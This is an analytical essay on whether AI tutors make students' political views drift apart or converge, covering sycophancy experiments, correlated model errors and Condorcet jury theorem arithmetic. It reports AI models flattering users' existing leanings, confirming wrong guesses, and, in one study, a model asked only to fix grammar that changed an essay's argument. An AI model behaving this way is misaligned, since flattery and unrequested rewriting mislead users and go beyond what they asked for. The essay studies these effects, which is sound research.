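Researchers tested the idea with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they gave their current guess and received another sequence. Someone who guessed "goes up by two" might get 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule. When the new sequences came from a random list of even numbers, 29.5% of people found the rule. When GPT-5.1 chose the sequences as it ordinarily would, only 5.9% did, much the same as when the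 researchers told it to confirm each guess (8.4%). People's confidence rose by 5 points on a 100-point scale with the ordinary model and fell by 57 with the random list.

Nobody in this experiment did the puzzle without an AI, though. People working alone also tend to test examples that fit their guess, so the result does not show that the model left participants worse off than they would have been alone. The puzzle was also low-stakes, and Batista and Griffiths say the effect on political beliefs could be weaker or stronger.

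Conlon and Schwardmann did include a group without AI, and their result is the best reason to doubt that sycophancy drives people apart. They gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest, how much to give to a stranger and whether to support a public policy. Everyone first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a sycophantic AI, which offered 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 SD closer together if they had used the AI than if they had decided without it. Even a version instructed to be more sycophantic did not drive them apart. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the AI to push people apart.

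The reason may be that a biased adviser still raises points people would not have thought of. If 63% more arguments support a person's leaning than oppose it, about 38 in every 100 still oppose it, and someone deciding alone might have thought of very few of those. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people also learn to discount flattery. Participants who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than the others, so students who are new to chatbots may be more vulnerable. In the number puzzle, by contrast, the model chose all the new evidence, and almost none of it contradicted people's guesses. A tutor that leans towards the student's side may do little harm as long as it still presents the other side.

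The experiments that lasted longer than one sitting looked at personal advice rather than politics. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. Compared with a neutral chatbot, a sycophantic one had no significant effect on their intellectual humility or on whether they rated themselves above average. This weakens the case that the overconfidence Rathje and colleagues measured would build up over time. But when 500 other people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them. Students who can choose their own tutor might do the same. This preference seems to have a limit, since Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable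 than the ordinary one.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships every day for five days. The chatbot either remembered earlier conversations, used a profile based on a survey, or had no information about them. People felt closer to the chatbot and found it more competent over the five days, but personalization made no difference to either. People with a personalized chatbot were also no more likely to accept impossible suggestions from it, and after the first day they were less inclined to take its advice. However, the number of personal details people shared rose faster when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. A tutor with memory might therefore gradually collect more of a student's opinions, which it could later reflect back.

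### Tailoring to the kind of student

A tutor can also adapt to who a student appears to be, even if the student has never expressed an opinion. *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (2024) tested models as teachers and found significant differences in how they treated students by race, gender, disability and income. Some groups could get explanations at the wrong level of difficulty, and some explanations the models wrote contained stereotypes.

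In a maths lesson, the likely harm is an explanation that is too easy or too hard. In civics, the same habit could determine which citizens hear which arguments. Suppose a tutor infers that a student comes from a poor family and gives her a simpler account of taxing the wealthy, which might leave out capital flight. She would then know fewer arguments than the student next to her, even though neither had told the tutor what they thought. A test that only looked for sycophancy would miss this, because the tutor is not agreeing with anything she believes.

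Adapting to a student's background can also be good teaching. A tutor that explains business taxes using the girl's family firm makes the lesson easier to follow. *LLMs are Biased Teachers* acknowledges that researchers still need to work out where relatable teaching becomes stereotyping. One possible rule for civics is to vary the examples from student to student but keep the set of arguments the same.

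### Drifting apart and drifting together

Sycophancy predicts that students will drift apart, and a default slant predicts that they will all drift the same way. The two predictions are compatible. Take two students who rate their support for taxing the wealthy at 40 and 60 out of 100. Suppose, to pick some invented numbers, that the tutor's default slant moves both of them up by 3 points, and that its sycophancy moves each of them 2 points further in the direction they already leaned:

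| | Sceptical student | Supportive student | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 60 | 50 | 20 |
| Default slant | +3 | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| Sycophancy | −2 | +2 | 0 | +4 |
| After | 41 | 65 | 53 | 24 |

A researcher who looked only at the average would report a drift in favour of the tax and miss the sycophancy. The gap alone would show polarization but not the slant. The sceptical student has moved slightly towards the tax, even though the tutor kept reassuring her.

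The reassurance may not be equally strong on both sides. In Elbouanani's simulated debates, the models accepted arguments for a conservative position 37% of the time when the debater argued from left-wing values, but 11% of the time when the debater argued from radical right-wing ones. The models conceded more to almost every debater as the conversation went on, but the difference remained. If a tutor made the supportive student 2 points more supportive and the sceptical one only half a point more sceptical, its sycophancy alone would raise average support by 0.75 points. However, further training on Grokipedia articles largely erased the models' preference for left-wing debaters, and slightly reversed it in the smaller of two Qwen models. The models that most students use may also behave differently.

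The two students' essays could also become more alike, as in the imagined class of thirty. Suppose the tutor gives both students the same four arguments and the same estimate of how much the tax would raise. It tells the sceptical student that she is right to worry about investment, and the supportive one that fairness is the main issue. They then hand in essays that reach opposite conclusions but use the same estimate and arguments.

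The tutor would have agreed with both students, but sharing the same facts would at least give them a common basis for argument, which people who read rival newspapers often lack. That advantage would shrink if tutors behaved like the chatbots in Bisbee's simulations, which expressed more or less confidence in a fact depending on who was asking.

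## Do people who learn from the same few models come to think alike?

Students who share a tutor may hand in essays with the same arguments even when they disagree. Students at a school that uses a different provider's tutor will end up with those arguments too if the two providers' models give similar answers and students adopt what they read. Researchers have mostly studied these two conditions separately, and there is stronger evidence that models give similar answers than that students adopt them.

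### How alike are the models?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 requests from real chatbot conversations, none with a single right answer, and gave each one to more than 70 models, 50 times per model. They turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. Different models' answers had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o even used some of the same phrases when asked to write an advertisement for phone cases.

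These figures make the models look more alike than they are. Jiang and colleagues compare them with the similarity of answers to unrelated questions, about 0.11. But any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and vocabulary, which raises their similarity. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, about the bottom of Jiang's range. Some sameness remained, at least within each model, since pairs of answers from one model scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

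To judge whether models' answers are unusually alike, we need to know how similar people's answers are. About 90% of the original models' metaphors for time involved a river, but people have been comparing time to a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that most of them had come from AI. Wenger and Kenett compared people and models on creative tasks and found that models' answers resembled each other much more than people's did.

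For civics, shared mistakes matter more than shared metaphors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. A student who checks her tutor's mistake with a second chatbot may therefore find it confirmed. More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes. The paper estimates that two models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time when both were wrong.

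Models would be expected to agree more often than random choice predicts, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Students who misunderstand tax brackets, for example, tend to make the same mistake even without AI. But tempting answers can't explain one case, in which a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed. Neither company had announced any connection between them. Two tutors with different brand names could therefore be running on nearly identical models.

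In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each give probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, on subjects such as geopolitics, economics and health. The outcomes were already known, and Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they rise and fall in perfect step. Spiro says the figure for human forecasters is usually 0.1 to 0.3, and concludes that the three models are in effect a single oracle with some noise.

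That conclusion is too strong, because both errors contain the same outcome, which makes them correlate. Two people who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, though all they would share is ignorance. Even independent random guesses would produce a high figure. If half of the events happen, and two people guess at random around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points, then

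*correlation = variance of outcomes ÷ (variance of outcomes + variance of guesses) = 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.04) ≈ 0.86*

This is higher than the models' 0.77. When Spiro excluded questions whose outcomes were probably in the models' training data, the correlation was 0.78, but on the remaining questions GPT-4o and Gemini did barely better than someone who always answers 50%. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a clearer sign of a shared bias.

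### Differences between countries and languages

Models from different countries can produce sharply different political judgements. For *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, then rate how favourable their own descriptions were. American models writing in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably, while Chinese models writing in Chinese favoured Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders. American models also differed from one another on progressive values, much as Gemini and GPT-5.5 differed in the *Washington Post*'s test.

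The comparison between American and Chinese models changes the language as well as the model. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, separated the two by testing 11 models from five countries in 16 languages. On each of 14 topics, each model wrote a case for, a case against and some neutral passages, and the researchers measured where the neutral passages fell between the two cases. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation and the choice of model for only 12%. The models' help with the two sides was most uneven on gender, immigration and climate change, where all 11 favoured the same side. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that nine models all leaned the same way on 8 of 24 political issues.

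Amayuelas and colleagues gave every model the same translated phrases, so an odd translation could have shifted all the models' answers in the same direction. If the result holds, switching providers will change the answers a school's students get less than one might expect, because most students in a class write in the same language. A bilingual student who asks the same question in Spanish at home might get a noticeably different account.

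All this systematic variation made up only 12% of the total, however. The other 88% came from differences between prompts on the same topic, such as which aspect they covered or whether they were for a news article. Thirty students could therefore get quite varied answers from one model if they each put a question in their own words, but they would probably lose much of that variety if they all pasted in the teacher's essay question.

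### Why rival companies build similar models

Some similarity between models is expected, since good models should agree about how tax brackets work. The rest probably begins with the training text. Every large model learns from much of the same public internet, so a popular account of a strike, or a popular mistake about taxes, can reach all of them.

Spiro offers some evidence that the models got their biases from people. Before ChatGPT appeared, Metaculus forecasters already overestimated the chances of events on much the same subjects as the models (a correlation of 0.87). The comparison covered only five subjects, so the match could be chance. If the biases did come from people, students would have met many of the same errors in books and newspapers anyway. A tutor might still make those errors harder to correct, because a student who consulted it as an independent check would get the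 common view again.

Post-training may then narrow the range of answers. Companies reward answers that people find helpful and safe, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that this suppresses anything likely to seem controversial. Companies that use similar raters and rules could end up with similar models even if they never copied each other. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the repeated phrases may also come partly from models learning from text that other models produced. Most companies keep the details of their training secret, so outsiders can't tell how much each cause contributes.

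### What conversations with six models did to opinion

People who use similar models don't necessarily come to think alike, since they bring different views and questions to the conversation. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) measured how the opinions of 4,088 Americans changed when they talked to one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. The study covered 65 proposals, such as giving every adult $1,000 a month or ending emissions from coal by 2035. About half concerned how chatbots should behave.

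Each participant rated proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, talked to a model, and then rated the proposals again. Three quarters of them, chosen at random, discussed the topic, for about ten minutes on average, and the rest talked about travel. The researchers told the models to act as discussion partners and did not give them a side to argue.

Hewitt and colleagues wanted to know whether the models' influence was good or bad. That is hard to judge when people disagree about the right answer, so they used deliberative polls as their standard. The political scientist James Fishkin developed these polls in the 1980s to find out what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue properly. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issue in small groups and let them question experts who disagree.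 Then they survey the same people again.

This standard evaluates how people change their minds, so a conservative and a progressive could both accept it even if they disagree on taxes. Participants hear from people unlike themselves, learn more about the issue and, if they change their views, do so for reasons they recognize. Someone still has to write the briefing materials and choose the experts, so the process can't be completely free of bias. The researchers took their 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023 and compared the changes in opinion.

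On average, talking to the models moved opinion in the same direction as the deliberative polls had. This held for both the political proposals and those about chatbots, and among supporters of each party. People who talked about travel showed no such pattern, so the topic of the conversation seems to have mattered. But the shared direction does not mean that the models worked in the same way as the polls, or that the polls had reached the right answer.

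The six models had similar effects on opinion, with no significant overall difference between them, even though participants found some much more enjoyable and convincing than others. The researchers could easily have missed moderate differences on a single topic, because only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model.

The polls and the conversations differed in what they did to disagreement:

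| Change on the 0–10 scale | Deliberative polls | Conversations with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of opinion (standard deviation) | −0.13 | +0.10 to +0.11 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | −0.31 | +0.03 |

The spread did not rise significantly more than it did among people who had talked about travel (p = 0.07), and the change in the party gap could easily have been due to chance. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain why the models, unlike the polls, did not bring people's views closer together, but they did not test this.

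The spread of opinion did not fall, which is good evidence that a ten-minute conversation with the models does not make people think more alike. But people can move in the same direction without moving closer together, as the sceptical and the supportive student would if their tutor had a default slant but no sycophancy. Many tutors with the same slant could therefore change which side has a majority without reducing disagreement.

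Whether such a pull is harmful depends on the views it leads to. If a deliberative poll shows what people would think after careful discussion, a tutor that moves students in the same direction may be doing part of a school's job. But this comparison only works for questions that have a recent poll. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because too much had changed since the last poll on it.

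Conlon and Schwardmann's participants did move closer together after talking to a sycophantic AI, but the study covered mostly economic decisions. Some of these had correct answers, such as how much tax somebody owes, and the AI made people more accurate on them by 0.12 standard deviations. Participants may therefore have converged partly because they learned the right answer, which would be less likely on a question about the voting system. Conlon and Schwardmann also measured the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions, whereas Hewitt measured the spread of everyone's opinions.

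### Forecasters before and after ChatGPT

Spiro also looked for signs that AI had influenced people outside an experiment. The study compared forecasters' combined predictions on 179 Metaculus questions just before ChatGPT launched in November 2022 with their combined predictions about three months later. The predictions had moved towards those of the three models, but also towards what eventually happened. After Spiro accounted for the movement towards the actual outcomes, the models' remaining influence was not statistically significant.

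The study had a statistical power of only 23%, so if the true influence were as large as Spiro's estimate, a study of this size would miss it about three times in four. Still, the result makes a large influence in those first months unlikely. For a gap of 10 percentage points between the models and the forecasters, the estimate implies that the models drew the forecasters 0.2 points closer, and the top of the 95% confidence interval implies 0.7 points.

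The models also had little chance to influence anyone. The ones Spiro used did not exist in early 2023, when forecasters could have consulted only the first version of ChatGPT. Metaculus users are practised forecasters who did much better than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them. A sixteen-year-old new to a topic has more reason to defer, but nobody has run a comparable study of students.

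### The same essay or the same opinion?

The evidence that AI makes people's work more alike is strongest for writing. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarizes the early findings. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, ideas from a model made individual stories better but more similar to one another. Padmakumar and He found that argumentative essays became less diverse when people wrote them with a post-trained model. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a study of 2,200 college admissions essays, in which each additional human-written essay added more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay.

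Newer work suggests that AI can also change what an essay argues. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Heavy use of the AI was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. But participants chose how much to use it, and those with no strong view may have been more willing to let it write for them.

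The researchers' second test avoids this problem. They took 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT, and had models from three companies revise them using the expert comments the students had received. The students' own revisions were small and went in different directions. The models made larger changes, which moved the essays in a common direction whichever model did the editing. One student had concluded that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. When asked only to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku dropped the "perhaps" and added that the country should wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently and enjoy their advantages.

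Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, found a similar pattern in social media posts. They told models from five families to improve posts on contested subjects while keeping their meaning. The models mostly tilted the posts in the same directions, for example towards gun control and against atheism.

How much variety survives seems to depend on when people bring in the AI. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports that, when people wrote metaphors with AI, most of the loss of variety came from letting it supply the ideas. When people came up with their own ideas and used AI for other parts of the work, the group's metaphors stayed diverse. In the imagined class of thirty, a girl who had already thought of asking how to value her family's firm could probably get help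 with her prose and keep her question.

None of these studies shows that the writers' beliefs became more alike. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) points out that essays can resemble each other in their claims, themes, examples or phrasing, and some of these similarities are better evidence of shared beliefs than others. In a study of 880,000 texts, Sourati and colleagues found that AI made the style more uniform but did not change the core content. Students could therefore write in a similar style and still hold different opinions.

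The text could still affect belief later, since the autocomplete experiments found that writing with an opinionated assistant shifts people's views. It could also leave students with the same reasons for different views, which an opinion survey like Hewitt's would miss. To tell these effects apart, researchers could randomly assign classes to write with or without a tutor, then question the students privately a month later without AI. They would need to ask each student for their own view and the best arguments on both sides. If the students who had used the tutor all listed the same four arguments, their thinking would have become alike as well as their essays.

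### Simulated societies

Because no experiment can follow a whole society for years, some researchers use simulations. Tsirtsis and colleagues built a mathematical model in which people on a social network repeatedly adjust their opinions after reading each other's posts, while an AI edits the posts. Each edit slightly shifts the opinions of readers, who then write posts of their own, so a small bias can grow. In simulations on a real network of Twitter accounts, the average opinion eventually moved by up to 8.9 times the bias of a single round of editing.

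The size of that figure depends heavily on how stubborn the simulated people are. In the simplest version of the model, everyone uses the AI and is equally stubborn, and

*final shift = (1 − s) ÷ (s + (1 − s) × a) × bias of one round of editing*

where *s* is the weight people keep on their original opinion and *a* is how strongly the AI pulls each post towards its own position. With a pull of 10%, people who give their original opinion a weight of 30% end up shifting by 1.9 times the bias. If they give it a weight of 50%, the shift is only 0.9 times the bias, so the network doesn't amplify it at all. Nobody knows which value would suit a school, where students also argue at lunch without an AI editing what they say.

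Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, simulated 50,000 group discussions in which language models played both the people and the AI they consulted. A neutral AI had more influence in groups of similar people than in mixed groups, perhaps because it brought in views the group lacked. They offer this as a hypothesis to test on real people. Their method may be especially unreliable for studying whether people come to think alike. If models answer more alike than people do, the simulated citizens would have started with too little variety.

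## Why does it matter to a democracy whether citizens' errors are shared?

A large group can reach the right answer even when many of its members are wrong, as long as their mistakes partly cancel out. Theories of epistemic democracy, which value democracy partly because it can reach correct or well-reasoned decisions, rely heavily on this fact. Shared mistakes don't cancel out, so a tutor that teaches the same mistake to a million students could do more damage to an election than a million students who each make their own.

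### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published the best-known version of the argument in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability of being right, which is more than one half, and whether one voter is right doesn't affect the chance that another is. Then the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the number of voters grows.

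If three voters are each independently right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such voters, it is right about 98% of the time. In a large electorate, the majority is very likely to be right even if each voter is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss. *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Estlund 1994) gives an example in which voters are right only 51% of the time, yet the majority is right 62% of the time with 250 voters and 98% with 10,000.

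The theorem also works in reverse. If voters are right 45% of the time, the majority in a large electorate is almost always wrong. Voters don't all have to be equally competent. Owen, Grofman and Feld showed in *Proving a distribution-free generalization of the Condorcet jury theorem* that the result in a very large group depends on whether average competence is above or below one half.

Independence is much harder to defend. A secret ballot stops people from copying each other in the voting booth, but two people who have never met can still make the same mistake because they read the same newspaper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls such influences common causes and notes that they usually make people more likely to be right or wrong together. An AI tutor that millions of students use would be a common cause.

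### One source that many voters repeat

Suppose a share *d* of the voters repeat whatever a common source tells them, while the rest judge for themselves and are right with probability *p*. When the source is wrong, everyone who repeats it is wrong too, so correct votes make up (1 − *d*) × *p* of the total in a large electorate. The majority survives the source's mistake only if that is more than half:

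*(1 − d) × p > ½, or equivalently d < 1 − 1 ÷ (2p)*

| How often independent voters are right | Share of voters who can repeat the source before its mistakes decide the vote | Votes per 100 that this share turns from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2% | 1 |
| 55% | 9% | 5 |
| 60% | 17% | 10 |
| 70% | 29% | 20 |

The last column can be roughly compared with the persuasion experiments. The earlier estimate was that a single slanted lesson, taken by half a year group, would move about 2 students in 100 from one side of an evenly divided question to the other, measured three weeks later. A shift that large could overturn a correct majority of 51 to 49, but not one of 60 to 40, so a modest influence is most dangerous on questions where people are barely better than chance.

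Now suppose that 30% of voters repeat the source, that the source is right 90% of the time, and that everyone else is right 60% of the time. When the source is right, 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72% of votes are correct. When it is wrong, only 42% are. The majority is therefore right exactly when the source is, which is 90% of the time, whereas without the source it would almost always be right.

However, the average voter is now right 69% of the time (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6), up from 60%. A trial that tested students one at a time would show that the tutor had made them better informed, but not that their majority had become less reliable.

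| Independent voters are right | What the other 30% of voters repeat | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Nothing (they judge for themselves) | almost always |
| 60% | One source | 90% |
| 60% | Three sources that err independently | 99.9% |
| 60% | Three sources that always err together | 90% |
| 45% | Nothing (they judge for themselves) | almost never |
| 45% | One source | 90% |

Three independent sources do so well because only a tenth of voters follow each one. If two are wrong, 52% of votes are still correct. The majority fails only when all three are wrong, which happens one time in a thousand. If the three always make the same mistakes, they do no better than a single source followed by the same voters.

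The bottom two rows show that the same dependence can also help. When most voters share a misconception, perhaps about tax brackets, a source that is usually right corrects the majority. People who worry about AI tutors tend to picture the 60% case, while those who welcome them tend to picture the 45% case. Both kinds of question surely exist, but nobody knows how common each is.

Someone also has to establish that the source is right 90% of the time. Epistocracy, the idea that the most competent citizens should rule, has a similar problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Estlund accepts that some people are more competent than others but rejects epistocracy because nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt. Citizens who lost their say under epistocracy could fairly object. The objection to a tutor is weaker because it doesn't take away anyone's vote, but a source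 that can decide elections needs better evidence of its accuracy than its provider's own test results.

The 30% figure is far higher than the effect ordinary chatbot use seems to have on opinions about policy. In the basic-income experiment, eight weeks with the covert chatbot shifted support by 1 percentage point, which was not statistically significant. The figure is more plausible for factual questions. People who judged news headlines with an AI's help scored about as well as they would have by deferring to it on three quarters of the items.

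The damage also depends on what the followers would otherwise do. If they stayed home, each remaining voter would be right 60% of the time, and the majority would again be almost certain to be right. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) proves a version of the jury theorem for voters who learn how reliable they are and abstain when they lack confidence. So a tutor might help an election more by teaching students to recognize when they don't know than by giving them an answer to repeat. But politicians may neglect the interests of people who don't vote.

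### Three models that count as one

Real sources fall somewhere between complete independence and always failing together. When *n* sources each give a numerical estimate, and every pair of errors has the same correlation *r*, their average is as precise as the average of this many independent sources:

*effective number of sources = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

If *r* is 0, three sources count as three, and if *r* is 1, they count as one. For the three models whose forecasting errors Spiro compared, the average correlation was 0.77, which gives

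*3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2*

Adding more models of the same kind would hardly help, because with errors correlated at 0.77, the effective number of independent models can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 1.3. By comparison, three people whose errors correlate at 0.2, a typical figure for human forecasters, count as 2.1 independent people.

The figure of 1.2 is probably too low, since the correlation of 0.77 partly results from comparing every forecast with the same outcomes. The formula also applies to averages of estimates, and a majority vote can behave differently. Suppose that the three sources in the table are all right or all wrong together on 77% of questions and err independently on the rest. The majority is then wrong with probability 0.77 × 0.1 + 0.23 × 0.028 ≈ 0.083, so it is right about 92% of the time, compared with 90% for a single source and about 97% for a majority of three independent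 ones.

Shared mistakes are also hard to notice. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a panel of advisers looks the same whether all of them are right or all are wrong. They also cite experiments in which people often treated correlated signals as independent. Someone who hears the same claim from a tutor, a classmate and a neighbour may count them as three independent sources when all of them got it from one model.

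### Following a leader without copying

Political theorists discussed common sources long before chatbots, usually calling them opinion leaders. John Rawls thought that voters clearly influence each other too much for Condorcet's theorem to apply. Estlund disagreed, arguing that the theorem requires whether one voter is correct to be independent of whether another is, and that two voters can rely on the same leader without violating this condition.

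In Estlund's example, the leader is right 80% of the time, and two voters each agree with the leader 60% of the time. Each voter is right 60% of the time, and both are right together 36% of the time, which is 0.6 × 0.6, so they are independent in the required sense. Listening to the leader also helps them, because each was right only 55% of the time in a version of the example without deference.

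These voters are selective about when they agree. Estlund contrasts them with someone who votes with the *New York Times* editorials seven times out of ten and thinks they know which three to reject, but chooses no better than at random. If the newspaper is right 70% of the time, this person is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. To preserve independence, they would have to be right at least 70% of the time, which takes real skill at recognizing when the newspaper is wrong.

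Estlund's example does not extend to a whole country. If voters are independent of one another, the squares of their correlations with a leader can't add up to more than 1. Each correlation in the example is about 0.10, so at most 96 voters could follow the leader and remain independent of one another. A leader with a noticeable influence on each of a million people must create some dependence between them.

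Estlund's point about skill still holds in a large electorate. Suppose again that 30% of voters follow a source and the rest are right 60% of the time. If a share *c* of the followers notice when the source is wrong and vote correctly, the majority survives the mistake when

*0.3 × c + 0.42 > 0.5*

This requires *c* to be only about 27%. Followers can also wrongly reject many of the source's correct answers, because the majority would still be right on those unless more than 73% of followers rejected them. A classroom test with planted errors would estimate *c* directly. But students who catch a third of a tutor's mistakes on average may all miss the same ones, so a school would need to know how many students catch each mistake.

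### How much correlation is too much?

Other theorists measure dependence by how strongly votes correlate. Ladha (1992), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes*, showed that a large majority still becomes almost certain to be right if the average correlation between voters is small enough. Pivato (2016), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, extended this to many other voting rules, provided the average correlation shrinks towards zero as the population grows. The correlation can shrink this way when people influence only their friends, because one circle's mistakes offset another's, or when everyone deliberates, as long as no individual is too influential.

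A tutor that reaches a fixed share of the population does not meet Pivato's condition, because two voters chosen at random are just as likely to share it in a large country as in a small one. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, gives a formula for the resulting correlation. If each voter follows the leader with probability *d*, the leader is right with probability *q*, and the average voter ends up right with probability *m*, then

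*correlation between two votes = d² × q × (1 − q) ÷ (m × (1 − m))*

For the electorate with one source, the correlation between people's votes is 0.3² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ (0.69 × 0.31) ≈ 0.04. This accompanies a drop in reliability from almost 100% to 90%, though a researcher who found a correlation that small would probably think it negligible.

The same correlation can also accompany a much bigger drop. Suppose the leader and the voters are each right 60% of the time, and each voter follows the leader with probability 0.2. The correlation is then 0.2² = 0.04. But when the leader is wrong, only 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of votes are correct, so the majority is right just 60% of the time. Judging the danger therefore requires knowing how good people's common source is, as well as how alike their answers are.

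### A crowd is only as good as its evidence

In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List argue that even an enormous jury cannot be more reliable than the evidence its members share. If the jurors in a trial all see the same forged letter, adding more jurors adds more readings of the letter but no new evidence.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) developed this into a new jury theorem. Condorcet's two main assumptions, that voters are independent and that each is better than chance, are hard to satisfy together when voters share a source. Their votes are independent only once the source's answer is held fixed, but when that answer is wrong, voters may no longer be better than chance (in the example, they are right 42% of the time). Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore assume only that circumstances favour the truth more often than they mislead, in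 the sense that a voter's probability of being right is more often a given distance above one half than the same distance below it. Larger groups then do better than smaller ones but remain fallible. As a group grows, its reliability approaches the probability that circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they are neutral.

Without that assumption, larger groups are not always more accurate. In the example, a random group of 25 voters would be right about 91% of the time, slightly more often than the whole country, because a small group sometimes contains enough independent voters to outvote those who follow the source.

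Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that their theorem restores the importance of deliberation and education. In Condorcet's version, neither seems to matter much, because a huge electorate is nearly infallible even if each voter is only slightly better than chance. If shared evidence limits how accurate the majority can be, a tutor that gives everyone better evidence raises that limit, and one that gives everyone the same misleading evidence lowers it.

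The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that sharing evidence through discussion makes people more alike but also gives each of them more to base a judgment on, which usually improves their judgment. The same could happen in the class of thirty that learns four arguments about taxing the wealthy, if most students would have thought of only one or two on their own. But the class would still lose the question about valuing a family firm, which only one girl might have asked.

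### Diversity and its critics

The economist Scott Page has a simple identity that shows when becoming more alike does harm. For any set of numerical estimates,

*squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates*

Suppose a tax would raise 10 billion, and two students estimate 6 billion and 12 billion. Their average, 9, has a squared error of 1. This equals the average of their individual squared errors (16 and 4, which average 10) minus the variance of their estimates (9). If a tutor then convinces both students that the answer is 8, the first student's estimate becomes more accurate and the second's is no worse, but the squared error of their average rises to 4. The average individual squared error falls by 6, but the variance falls by 9 because the students no longer disagree. Had the tutor said 9.5, both students' estimates and their average would have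 become more accurate.

In 2004, Lu Hong and Page made the bolder claim that a diverse group of problem solvers can outperform a group of the best ones. For example, suppose a committee wants to improve a tax, and the possible designs score 1, 2, 3 or 4. Anna can turn design 1 into 3 and design 2 into 4, but she cannot improve 3. Ben can only turn 3 into 4. From a random starting design, Anna reaches an average score of 3.5 and Ben 2.75. Two people who think exactly like Anna would still average 3.5, because neither can improve 3, while Anna and Ben together always reach 4.

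In Hong and Page's theorem, the group of the best solvers consists of near-copies of one excellent solver who sometimes gets stuck, while the random group is large enough that somebody can always find an improvement. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that these assumptions practically contain the conclusion, so the theorem provides no evidence about real teams. Real experts are not copies of each other, and a random group may contain nobody who knows how to fix a tax.

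Thompson's objection is a persuasive warning against using the theorem to choose a committee. It has less force against the worry about tutors, because the worry is that they will make people more like copies of each other. If every student learns the same methods from the same model, they may all get stuck at design 3. Whether tutors have this effect is an empirical question that can't be settled with the theorem.

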